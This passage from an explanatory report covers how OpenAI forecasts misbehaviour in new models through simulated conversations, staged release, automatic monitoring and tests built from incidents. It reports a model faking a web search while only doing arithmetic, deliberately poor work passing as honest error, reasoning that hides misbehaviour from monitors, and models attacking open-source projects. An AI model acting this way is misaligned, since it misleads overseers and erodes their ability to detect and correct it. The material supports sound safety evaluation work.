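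OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The conversations came only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. According to AlgeriaTech News, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, which is close to chance. The simulation also revealed a behaviour in GPT-5.1 that ordinary tests had missed. In this behaviour, called "calculator hacking", the model used its web tool to do arithmetic and acted as though it had run a search.

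Predicting whether a behavior will become more or less common is easier than predicting its rate. A method could correctly predict that a new model will deceive users less often and still be wrong about the rate by a factor of ten. But knowing the direction of the change is enough to warn a company that a release would make something worse.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* suggests that the results are realistic because the model doesn't know it is in a test. This is less true of agents, which use tools and can examine their surroundings. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another language model imitating the tools' responses. When a judge compared Astra's simulated run with the original, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% that perfect imitation would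 give.

An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce roughly 630 serious flags, though the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of about 430 to 880.

OpenAI replaced only the model's final turn in each task, so the simulation would miss problems that build up over a long job. It also reuses requests people made to older models, so it would miss the new kinds of work that a more capable model attracts. OpenAI regards the results mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, since customers give the model different tasks.

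### Staged release and monitoring

In a *staged release*, a company gives a model to a few users first and to more people later if nothing goes wrong. The early users are real rather than simulated, and they can generate far more cases than a test. A test of 3,000 trials has a 97% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. In a limited release with 100,000 uses a day, the same failure has a 95% chance of appearing within three days.

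OpenAI released Astra in stages. It first restricted the model's use inside the company and required it to pass alignment tests before more staff could use it as a coding agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company then gave access to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to all paying users over the following days. OpenAI says internal use shaped the launch safeguards. That is some evidence that the first stage was useful, though it doesn't show how many problems each stage caught or missed.

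A few days are enough to reveal frequent failures that someone notices immediately, but not harm that develops slowly or is discovered months later, as the Medicare breach was. The first users may also be unrepresentative. Large organisations with their own security staff tend to use a model more carefully than the public does, and criminals may not have access yet.

The benefit of staging also depends on someone noticing the failures. OpenAI now runs an automatic monitor on every use of Astra that involves tools. Inside the company, the monitor alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI also watches higher-risk accounts more closely and has the model refuse a wider range of their requests.

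Because serious failures are rare, even a good monitor produces many false alarms. Suppose a million tasks include 630 serious failures, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other tasks. It would catch 567 failures and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be mistaken. A large company could review all of these almost 1,600 warnings, but the other 63 failures would go unnoticed.

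These figures are invented, and the real error rates depend on the kind of failure. OpenAI expects its monitors to detect most highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Subtler failures are harder to detect, because deliberately poor work can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so monitoring that reasoning has become less reliable while companies depend on monitoring more.

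### Learning from incidents

Incident reports can supply test cases that nobody would have thought of. OpenAI's ExploitGym test came from the Hugging Face incident, and the AI Security Institute based its exercises on cases where models had attacked real open-source projects. Both tests were useful, since one clearly separated Astra from Sol and the other revealed a problem that remained in Astra.

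However, a test based on an incident mainly checks for a repeat of that incident. KataGo's training on ring positions had the same limitation. Evaluators can reduce this by changing the details of the incident, as the institute did when it compared vague instructions with explicit ones. Failures fell from 60 to 2 with the explicit instructions, which showed developers that they can prevent most of these attacks by stating the limits more clearly.

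Reports also have to arrive quickly to be of much use. OpenAI completed and released GPT-6 Astra between the Medicare breach in June and mid-September, and for most of that time the Australian government did not know there was anything to investigate.
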